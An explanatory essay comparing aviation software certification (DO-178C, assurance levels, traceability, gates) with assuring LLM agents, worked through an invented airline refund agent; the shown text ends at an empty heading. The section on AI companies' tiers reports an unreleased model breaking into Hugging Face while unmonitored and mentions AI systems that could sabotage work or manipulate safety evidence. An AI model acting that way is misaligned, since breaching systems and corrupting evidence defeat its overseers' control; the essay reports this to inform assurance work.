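# Which assurance methods from certified software still work on LLM agents

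## What certified software relies on and how an LLM agent differs

In software certification, a manufacturer gives a public authority written evidence that its software is fit for a use in which failure could hurt people. Aircraft, trains and medical devices go through some version of this process. The methods developed around ordinary programs, which engineers write line by line to meet requirements they have already agreed on. An LLM agent, by contrast, combines a large language model with some ordinary code and carries out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a booking system or a payment service. Companies now give agents jobs in which mistakes can lose money or do worse harm, so somebody has to judge whether a given agent is good enough for its job.

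There is no settled procedure for that judgment, even in aviation. Morris and Brat (2025), in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a NASA presentation, say that conventional systems have a path, though an expensive and inefficient one, and doubt whether one exists yet for systems with AI in them. Some of the old methods may still work on agents, but finding out which ones requires first looking at what they assume.

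### How DO-178C works

The main guidance for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it, and it replaced DO-178B in January 2012. In its circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable but not mandatory way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. The European regulator, EASA, takes the same position. Military authorities such as Australia's DASA also apply it to defence aircraft.

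The work begins well before anyone writes code. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) describes how engineers define what the aircraft and its systems must do, following a companion guide called ARP4754A. In parallel, they assess safety under another guide, ARP4761. They list the ways each function could fail and rank the failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The assessment produces safety requirements and a software level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for harmless ones.

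DO-178C applies only after that. The developer writes plans and agrees them with the authority. The team turns the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then into source code and an executable program. If new requirements arise along the way, the team sends them back to the safety engineers, who check whether they create a new hazard. Verification, which consists of reviews, analyses and tests, takes the most effort. Of the 71 objectives that a developer must show it has met for the most critical software, 43 concern verification (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). Configuration management records which version of each item the evidence refers to, and quality assurance checks that the team followed its plans.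 The documents listed in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) range from a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to a Software Accomplishment Summary. The authority finally approves the aircraft or the piece of equipment, never the software on its own.

DO-178C is mostly about verification, which checks software against its requirements. Validation, which checks whether the requirements are the right ones, happens upstream. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the software process assumes the requirements it receives are correct and complete.

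Five practices carry most of the weight:

- Assurance levels fix how much verification a piece of software needs, according to the worst harm its failure could do.
- Traceability, a set of recorded links between requirements, design, code and tests, lets a reviewer find both requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody required.
- Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and so points to code that may do something unintended.
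- Formal proof establishes by mathematics that a property holds for every input, including all those that nobody thought to test.
- Independent checking gives the review to someone other than the author, who would be likely to repeat the same misreading.

### The model and the harness

An agent has two parts, and they differ so much that anyone assuring it has to treat them separately.

The model is the trained network alone. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The serving software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which a training procedure sets without an engineer choosing each one. This process produces only text, so a model on its own cannot move a passenger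 to another seat.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It builds the prompt, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. It parses the model's output, makes any tool calls it finds and feeds the results back to the model. It also applies limits, such as a maximum number of steps. One useful kind of limit is a gate, which is deterministic code that allows or refuses a tool call before the call takes effect. Because engineers wrote the harness to do particular things, the methods of DO-178C fit it about as well as they fit any other program.

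### The airline agent

An invented airline makes a convenient test case. Its customer service agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and has three tools: it can look up a booking, change a seat and issue a refund. It may issue a refund only if

identity verified AND (fare refundable OR airline cancelled the flight).

Refunds above 500 dollars go to a person. The refund rule has three yes-or-no conditions, which make eight combinations, and it permits a refund in three of them. DO-178C does not cover this system because the standard applies to airborne software. The system is small enough to work through by hand, but its volume is realistic enough for rare mistakes to matter. At 10,000 conversations a day, a mistake that occurs in one conversation in a thousand happens ten times a day.

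Suppose a customer writes that the airline cancelled her flight and she wants her money back. The harness sends her message to the model in a prompt. The model's output contains a call to the lookup tool, so the harness queries the booking system, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model. After a few more rounds, the output contains a call to refund 310 dollars. The harness executes the call or a gate blocks it, and the customer gets a reply. A run is one such execution, from first input to final state. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

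The airline can write the refund rule into the prompt in plain English, as a policy rule, and rely on the model to follow it, or it can code the rule into a gate. Two of the conditions suit a gate well, because the fare type and the cancellation are fields in a database. Identity is trickier. If the customer types in a one-time code and the harness checks it, the gate can use the result of that check. If the model decides from the conversation that she has proved who she is, the gate has only the model's judgment to rely on, and a customer who persuades the model also passes the gate's identity check.

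### Where the variation comes from

An LLM agent may do different things when given the same conversation twice. This has several causes, and engineers can remove some more easily than others.

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. The serving software usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computed. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one, but in practice the output usually still isn't repeatable.

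Computer arithmetic is part of the explanation. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while subtracting the huge number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Summing one list of eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different results.

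The order of the additions can change from one request to the next because the batch size changes. A shared server processes requests from many users together, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on how many requests are in the batch. The rounding in one customer's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. A popular theory instead attributes the changes to the graphics chips on which models run, because they do thousands of calculations in parallel and finish them in unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical down to the last bit. Differences in rounding usually have no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then builds on a different text.

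The company measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

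Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new code was slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one, which is about 1.6 times as long as the standard. The company had put little effort into optimising the code, so the slowdown may well shrink. A different chip or software version can still change the numbers. Whoever operates the server has to install the fix, so an airline that rents its model through a vendor's interface cannot do that itself.

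None of this addresses the last source of variation, the tools. If a flight is late at 9:00 and cancelled by 9:05, an agent that refuses a refund at 9:00 and grants it at 9:05 has behaved correctly both times. Ordinary software that reads live data varies in the same way. Testers deal with this by replacing the live system with a simulated one whose answers they control, and they can do the same for an agent.

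An operator can largely achieve repeatability by spending money, at least under test conditions. If certification depended only on repeatability, the main obstacle would be cost.

### What DO-178C asks about determinism

People often claim that certification depends on determinism. AFuzion's *UAM Testing*, an article from an aviation software vendor, says that safety-critical standards "REQUIRE determinism". Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* says more cautiously that DO-178B "lays great stress on determinism and predictability".

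The explicit rule about determinism is narrower and applies to tools, such as code generators, that developers use to make or check airborne software. A research report for the FAA traces it to a passage in DO-178B that allows only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that produce "the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. DO-178C moved the details of tool qualification into a separate document, DO-330, which still requires applicants to address determinism. The seven development objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues list for the airborne software itself call for things like requirements, an architecture and source code, and don't mention determinism.

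The FAA found the strict reading too restrictive even for tools. An FAA order quoted in the same report accepts a tool whose output varies if the applicant can show that every possible variation is correct. The order keeps the strict reading for tools that affect the final program on the aircraft. The report's researchers disliked the looser version because a mathematical function cannot have two outputs for one input, but they also concluded that nobody could realistically test for the strict one. One vendor they interviewed offered as evidence the more than 6,000 models that customers had already built with the tool.

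Multicore processors raised a similar difficulty. According to Rapita Systems' *Our certification authorities are never satisfied with the evidence provided*, these processors cannot meet the DO-178C definition of determinism, and the regulators' guidance on them uses a milder definition from another standard, which requires a predictable and repeatable outcome within a set time. Wilkinson and colleagues noted that all physical systems have some randomness, decided that "deterministic" was too complex a term to be useful, and dropped it from the rest of their report.

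The looser reading for tools is worth trying on the airline agent. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and a customer does not care which of 80 polite wordings confirms her refund, but it does matter whether the refund should have gone out. Showing that every possible reply is acceptable looks hopeless, but it looks feasible to show that every refund the system issues satisfies a three-condition rule, provided a gate has to approve each one.

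So the common claim is wrong about the text of DO-178C, or at least much too broad, though it has some basis. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes civil aviation certification as based on the premise that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. This premise is more demanding than repeatability, and it combines several assumptions that the word "deterministic" tends to obscure.

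### Four assumptions behind the word

The first is repeatability, which means that the same input gives the same output. It lets a tester count one passing test as evidence about future runs, and it lets an engineer reproduce a failure and check that a repair has worked. An agent lacks repeatability by default, though work like that of Thinking Machines can restore it for the model. But repeatability doesn't make an agent correct, since an agent that sends a refund to the wrong person will do so again whenever it gets the same input.

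Certified software also relies on continuity, the assumption that similar inputs give similar outputs. Testers can only try a small sample of inputs, so they group inputs that the program should treat alike and try a few from each group. Ordinary software has abrupt jumps too, such as the airline's rule that treats 500 dollars and 501 dollars differently, but someone wrote that jump into the requirements and the code, so testers know to try values on both sides of it. Nobody has a list of the jumps in a trained network. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that even a network that no longer learns can respond unsafely in some region of inputs that verification did not cover. At the airline, a customer who writes "please refund me" and one who tells a long story about a funeral may get different decisions even if their bookings are identical. Fixing the order of addition doesn't prevent this, because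 the two messages are different inputs.

A third assumption, intent, is that every behaviour exists because a requirement called for it. Engineers working to DO-178C link each piece of code to a requirement and treat any code without one as a defect to explain or remove. A model can already write poetry, discuss tax law and play a character before the airline tries to restrict it to three tools and a refund policy. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map a network's individual weights to the functions it performs. They find a way to meet DO-178C's objectives with a neural network, but only for low-criticality software, where the standard does not require the links they cannot supply. This is probably the hardest of the four assumptions to repair, because the failure is in the connection between what people asked for and what they got.

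The last is stability, meaning that the system in service is still the one the authority approved. In aviation, engineers do an impact analysis before modifying a system. They work out how the change could affect the original safety assessment, then confirm the answer after verifying the new version. Trained components can fit into this scheme if nobody retrains them in service. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the first certification efforts focus on such "frozen" models, and that a frozen model on suitable hardware may be deterministic. Dmitriev and colleagues also exclude systems that keep learning in operation.

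A language model's weights normally stay fixed between releases too, so the airline's agent is frozen in this narrow sense. However, the vendor may replace the model with a newer one, or someone in customer service may edit the prompt after a complaint. If the harness saves notes from past conversations and puts them into later prompts, the agent's behaviour changes with experience. It then comes close to what Wilkinson and colleagues call an adaptive system, even though its weights have not changed.

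## Setting the assurance level from the harm a failure could do

Thorough checking takes a lot of work, and most software doesn't need it. A fault in a cabin reading light could do far less harm than a fault in the flight controls. Engineers therefore set the assurance level before verification starts, based on the harm a failure could do.

### From a list of failures to a level

Engineers assessing an aircraft's safety consider several ways each function could fail. It might stop, give a wrong result, or act when it shouldn't. If an altitude display goes blank, for example, the pilots can see that it has failed and turn to the standby instrument. If it shows a plausible but wrong altitude, they may believe it, so engineers normally rate that failure as more severe. The worst failure the software could cause or contribute to determines its assurance level, and that level determines which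 DO-178C objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to some on board, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Much smaller safety margin or much higher crew workload | 62 | 5 |
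| D | Minor | Inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who verifies an item cannot be its author.

The number of objectives rises unevenly between levels. Moving from Level D to Level C adds 36, largely because Level D leaves out most checks on the detailed design and the source code. Moving from B to A adds only two. One is a stricter test coverage criterion, and the other is a check on any machine code the compiler added that has no counterpart in the source. Most of the extra burden at Level A comes from independence, which applies to 30 objectives instead of the 18 at Level B.

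### What a level claims

A software level tells the developer how hard to look for design errors. It does not tell anyone how often the software will fail.

Aviation sets failure-rate limits for whole systems. A catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate the hardware's share of that because parts wear out at rates they can measure. Software doesn't wear out. It fails when its inputs reach a mistake in the code. Under DO-178C, engineers therefore may not turn a software level into a failure rate and use it in the safety calculation. They couldn't measure such a low rate by testing either, because the tests would take far too long.

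IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, treats software much as aviation does. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs) and gives developers tables of recommended software techniques that become more demanding with the level. Each level also has a range of target failure rates, but these apply to the complete safety function, not to the software alone. For a system that works continuously, the target is between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million at SIL 1, and between one in 100 million and one in a billion at SIL 4. A system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown valve, has a separate scale, from one failure in 10 to 100 demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4.

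Carmakers use ISO 26262, under which engineers grade the severity of the injury, the exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters) and the controllability (whether the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm). A fault gets the top level, ASIL D, if it could kill, the situation comes up on almost every drive, and fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm. Lowering any one grade by one class reduces the level to C. Below ASIL A is "quality management", which means ordinary good practice with no special safety requirements.

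Controllability is a useful idea for agents, because people can reverse some of an agent's mistakes and not others.

### Whether rigour buys reliability

Critics have long objected that nobody has shown that the prescribed work makes software more reliable. If the levels work as intended, Level A software should contain fewer dangerous mistakes than Level B software. Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003) reports that British analysts re-examined the certified software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and found many remaining flaws and no clear difference between Level A and Level B.

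Airliners have flown an enormous number of hours on software developed this way, and investigators have hardly ever traced a fatal accident to code that departed from its requirements. Defenders cite this record, and it is good evidence for the regime as a whole. It is much weaker evidence for the individual levels, because careful companies, experienced engineers or conservative designs could have produced the same record.

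The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The flight control software that pushed the nose down broadly did what its requirements specified. But Boeing had graded its unintended activation in normal flight as only "major", which allowed the design to rely on a single sensor. During development, Boeing also raised how far the software could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the grade. All later assurance work depends on the first judgment of severity, which can become outdated when someone gives the software more authority.

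LLM agents have no comparable service record. A company that applies the levels to an agent is relying on a practice supported mainly by its history with a different kind of software.

### What breaks for an agent

The procedure needs a complete list of the system's functions, which an engineer can write for an altitude display but not for a general-purpose agent. Nobody can list everything a language model might do with a web browser and permission to run commands on a computer, so nobody can work through all the ways it might fail.

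The harm the worst failure could do also depends much more on the agent's tools than on its model. The same model could summarise restaurant reviews in one product, where a mistake barely matters, and operate valves in a chemical plant in another. It therefore makes no sense to assign the model one assurance level and use it in every product.

Once the level is set, the hardest problem is knowing how much the extra work required at a higher level will reduce a model's mistakes. With ordinary code, a reviewer finds a wrong line, a programmer corrects it, and the tests confirm the correction. When testers find that a model mishandles a certain kind of request, the developer can train it further, but the training may change its behaviour on other requests too. More careful data selection and more testing probably help, but nobody knows by how much, so "Level A" would be meaningless for a model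 alone.

### Grading the airline's tools

Setting the assurance level by the harm a failure could do still works if the list contains the agent's tools instead of everything the model can do. At the airline, the model can affect the world only through its three tools and its replies to customers.

To grade them, the airline has to decide how many conversations a credible failure would affect. One is too few, because a flaw in a prompt affects every similar conversation and customers share tricks online. Suppose that a flaw affects one conversation in 20 for a day before staff notice it, or 500 of the 10,000 daily conversations. Suppose also that the airline calls a failure high if it costs more than 100,000 dollars a day or does irreversible harm, medium if it costs between 5,000 and 100,000 dollars, and low below that. The costs here are invented, but the airline could replace them with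 its own.

| Action | Worst credible failure | Effect of 500 failures | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | A stranger learns where and when a passenger is travelling | Nobody can undo it | High |
| Issue a refund | 500 dollars goes to someone who isn't entitled to it | 250,000 dollars | High |
| Reply | A false promise, which one customer in ten enforces for 300 dollars | 15,000 dollars | Medium |
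| Change a seat | A passenger loses a seat, and staff spend 20 dollars' worth of time restoring it | 10,000 dollars | Medium |

The lookup tool gets a high grade, even though it changes nothing, because it could reveal someone's flight to a violent former partner, and that disclosure can't be undone. The seat tool does make changes, but staff can usually correct them before departure.

Replies belong in the table because a reply can cost money even when the agent calls no tools. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling.

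The refund row assumes that ordinary code enforces the 500-dollar limit. If the limit appears only in the prompt, the worst credible refund is the price of the most expensive booking the tool can reach. If that is a 12,000-dollar group booking, 500 failures would cost 6 million dollars. A gate that checks only the amount would cut that to 250,000 dollars.

Grading tools one at a time can miss harm from combinations. A tool that reads internal files and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can send the files to a stranger. The airline's four kinds of action form only six pairs, which someone can check in an afternoon. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs, plus longer chains. For such an agent, removing tools it doesn't need is probably a better use of time than grading them all.

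### Lowering the model's level with a gate

Certified industries rarely hold every component to the highest level. They put a simpler component around a complicated one and hold the simpler one to the stricter level. Under DO-178C, if a monitor catches a function's dangerous failures, the monitor takes the level set by the worst of those failures, and the function's level can drop to the one set by the harm from losing the function. ISO 26262 similarly lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between one component that meets all of ASIL D and another that needs only quality management.

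A gate can do the same for the refund tool. If it checks all three conditions of the refund rule and the 500-dollar limit, and the harness checks identity with a one-time code, the gate carries the high grade. The model can no longer cause a wrong refund, so its worst failure is failing to request a refund that a customer is owed. If 500 customers then each have to phone a person, at 8 dollars a call, the airline loses 4,000 dollars, and the model's part of the refund function drops to the low grade. The gate is also short enough for an engineer to prove it correct.

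The rule applies only if no single fault can disable both the function and the monitor, and this condition is easy to break in an agent. If the gate takes the fare type from the model's refund request, a model that misreads the booking also makes the gate fail. The gate has to fetch the fare type from the booking database itself, and it has to get the result of the identity check directly from its source too.

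The lookup tool can also have a gate that returns only the booking for which the customer has entered a code. Replies are harder to gate because nobody can write a three-condition rule for whether a paragraph of English misleads a customer. The part of the agent that writes replies therefore keeps its medium grade, and the airline has to rely on testing and monitoring there.

### Tiers that regulators use for AI

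Regulators and AI companies have built tiers of their own, and not all of them start from the harm.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning grades aviation AI by how much authority the human keeps. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works in a team with one, and Level 3 AI acts largely or entirely alone. Each level has two sublevels, A and B. An agent that recommends a refund for an employee to approve resembles Level 1B, while one that issues refunds as an employee watches and can step in is closer to 2B. These levels don't show how much harm a mistake could do, so EASA also keeps the traditional assurance level, and the required work depends on both. A higher AI level mainly adds evidence about how people and the system share tasks and whether people can understand and override the system. Evidence about data and training comes from a separate process called learning assurance.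 The paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 for later.

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use, as a proxy for the harm expected from them. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk, including AI that selects job applicants or decides on credit. Some systems have only transparency duties, and the rest have almost no new duties. Providers of high-risk systems need risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself, which is much less independence than Level A software needs. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

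The airline's agent isn't on the high-risk list. The main duty that applies to it is to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, and removing the refund limit wouldn't change that. A legal class like this is too coarse to replace the airline's own grading. The Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models, based on capability. It presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and then requires extra evaluation, incident reporting and security.

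### Tiers that AI companies use for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI grade models mostly by their capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work. It depends on use as well as capability, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Of all the company tiers, this one comes closest to grading an agent by its tools. The last threshold covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

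The first version of the policy was more like DO-178C. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic set required mitigations for each capability level and committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead, it recommends that a developer past a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, with a higher standard for higher thresholds. For automated research, the analysts should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plans are more modest, but they include outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the research threshold.

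Such an argument can be quite detailed. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a reader can challenge any of them. But two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the argument is strong enough, whereas they would normally agree on whether a developer had delivered the tests for a DO-178C objective.

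The research threshold shows how loosely a capability tier can be tied to present harm. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one, so if the baseline were a ninefold gain a year, the doubled pace would be 81-fold (9 × 9). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the unpublished figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed.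 On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An aviation authority would find it strange to assign a level on that basis, but a company that waits for proof of acceleration may get it too late.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The definitions refer to consequences, but the tests measure capability and, in cybersecurity, autonomy as well. For example, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention".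 On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule this out for its upcoming model Astra, so it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time.

Capability tiers leave out needed protection if the first estimate of a model's capability is too low, a weakness aviation engineers would recognise from the 737 MAX. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist said the model was not being monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for its more capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing, and announced in August that it was rewriting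 the framework. It also wants structured safety arguments before major training runs continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The airline can use a vendor's tier to learn about the model, but the tier can't replace the grades in the airline's own table. A Critical rating for hacking doesn't make a model more likely to misread a fare type. The rating would matter a great deal if a programmer gave the agent a fourth tool that runs commands on the airline's servers, and the airline would then have to grade the agent again.

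## Writing requirements and tracing them to tests

The assurance level determines how thoroughly a team must check a system. In certified software, the team checks the system against written requirements. Recorded links connect these requirements to the code and tests, and reviewers can follow the links in either direction.

### From requirement to code and back

The airline's refund gate is ordinary code, so it can have the full chain from requirements through code to test results. The system requirement might be that the airline pays refunds only to customers entitled to them. A high-level software requirement makes this exact: the gate shall refuse a refund unless the customer has proved their identity and either the fare is refundable or the airline cancelled the flight. Low-level requirements add the details a programmer needs, such as that the gate reads the fare type from the booking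 database and refuses the refund if the database doesn't respond within two seconds. Programmers implement each low-level requirement in a few lines of code. Testers write test cases from the requirements, because tests based on the code would repeat its mistakes. They link each test case to its requirement and each recorded result to its test case.

Following the links downward, from requirement to code to test, shows whether anything required is missing. If the 500-dollar limit links to no code, somebody forgot to write the code. If it links to code but no test, nobody has checked that code.

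Tracing the code back up to the requirements shows that it contains nothing the requirements don't cover. Suppose a reviewer finds a line in the gate that approves every refund for gold members, and no requirement mentions gold members. Either the airline wants this and forgot to write it down, or a programmer added it while debugging and never removed it. Tests written from the requirements would probably miss the line, because nobody would think to test a refund for a gold member.

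A link between a requirement and a test shows only that somebody connected them. A reviewer still has to read both and judge whether the test checks the requirement.

### Where the chain breaks in a model

The model can have high-level requirements, such as "the agent shall not promise compensation that the policy doesn't allow". But nobody can write the low-level requirements that would connect these to the weights, because one weight can contribute to many behaviours. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on aviation's planned standard for machine learning, describes the low-level design of a trained model as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

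Testing can partly replace the downward links, since testers can check whether the agent meets a requirement without knowing which weights are responsible. Nothing similar replaces the upward links. A reviewer can ask for the reason behind each line of the gate's code, but there is no comparable list of the things a model does. If the model is more generous to customers who mention a lawyer, the reviewer won't find a line of code that shows it. Tests may happen to catch this behaviour, but tracing can't rule it out.

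### Rules with more than one reading

Writing requirements in natural language causes problems even before anyone tries to trace them to the model's weights. In *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark from the customer service company Sierra, an agent follows a written airline policy while it talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a simulated database. One rule covers certain customers, including gold members, who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel their booking. After confirming the facts and making the change, the agent "can offer a certificate as a gesture", worth $50 per passenger.

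*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines a case in which a gold member complains about a delay and the benchmark's official answer gives him 50 dollars. Another group of researchers audited the same case and found that he didn't want to change or cancel anything, so on a strict reading of the rule he gets nothing. On a looser reading, the rule describes one situation in which the agent can offer a certificate and leaves others open. It is also unclear from the word "can" whether the agent must make the offer to someone who qualifies and asks.

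The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), rules out the looser reading by adding a sentence that forbids compensation for any reason not on the list. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* quotes the clause with this newer wording, yet the official answer is still 50 dollars. Apparently, somebody tightened the rule without tracing it to the tests.

### Learning assurance

In aviation, the plan is to put requirements on the data and the training, through EASA's learning assurance, because they can't be put on individual weights. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the definition of learning assurance, which in short requires the developer to provide adequate confidence that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough, including on unseen inputs.

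The developer first defines the operating domain, the conditions in which the component has to work. For a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, this might be a range of aircraft weights, altitudes and winds. The training and test data have to cover that domain without important gaps, and their labels have to be correct. Once the model is trained, the developer measures its accuracy on independent data and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. EASA also wants a numerical bound on how well the model generalises to new inputs. Finally, because engineers train the network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small aircraft computer, they have to show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.

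This process still lets an auditor trace a particular version of the model back through its training run to the data. That helps find the cause of a fault, but it doesn't give a reason for everything the network does.

Collins Aerospace has tried the approach on a real product, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network needs only Level D because the pilot makes the decision. The company gave the FAA a description of the network's operating domain, data, training and test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

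The planned standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would give developers a common process, but its publication has slipped. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

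The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It also goes only up to Level C. The published scope doesn't mention LLMs, but they almost certainly fall outside it. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token of existing text, which arguably counts as supervised learning because the text supplies the answer. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying answers. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a later issue, and its analysis of what that would require is due in June 2027.

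The operating domain would be a problem even in a later issue, because nobody can describe the possible inputs to a general-purpose model as they can describe altitudes and winds. The airline can narrow the domain to questions about its own bookings in the languages it supports, and collect test conversations that cover it. It can also repeat its tests on the model version the vendor serves. But it can't meet the data requirements, because the vendor chose the training data and the airline has never seen it.

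Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity, and show that the deployed system meets them. That approach suits the airline better because it can examine only the finished model.

### Looking inside the model

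Training-data attribution and interpretability might eventually restore some of the missing links. Attribution methods estimate which training examples most influenced a given output. Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside the network led to that output.

Suppose the airline's agent keeps offering vouchers that nobody authorised. Attribution might trace the behaviour to old customer service transcripts in the training data, and interpretability might find an internal signal for an angry customer that triggers the offer. Either finding could help the vendor correct the model, but both investigations start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. To show that the model contains nothing unintended, a reviewer would need a complete account of what the network's parts do, and nobody has produced one for a large language model. When Anthropic's researchers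 traced the computations behind individual answers in 2025, they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods may do better, but explaining one answer doesn't rule out surprises in the next. For now, these methods are useful for diagnosis but don't supply the missing lower half of the traceability chain.

### Specifications that AI companies publish

The airline's agent also inherits requirements from the model's vendor, and some vendors publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules for whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, the developer and the user want different things. Many of its rules come with sample conversations showing good and bad replies, which can partly serve as test cases. In 2025 OpenAI said it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude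 models relies more on explanations of values and on the model's judgment, with only a few absolute prohibitions. That may well produce better behaviour in unforeseen situations, but it is harder to trace because a tester can't easily turn "use good judgment" into a test with one right answer.

Tests can also reveal faults in the specification itself. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines generated more than 300,000 requests in which two reasonable principles conflict and gave them to 12 models. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases, and strong disagreement was a good sign that the specification was contradictory or vague. The airline can apply this idea with little effort by running the same test several times. If the decisions differ, someone should reread the rule before concluding that the model is at fault.

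A vendor's specification can't replace the airline's policy, since it contains nothing about refundable fares. The airline can use it mainly to find out what the model should do in cases the policy doesn't cover.

### Tracing rules to recorded runs

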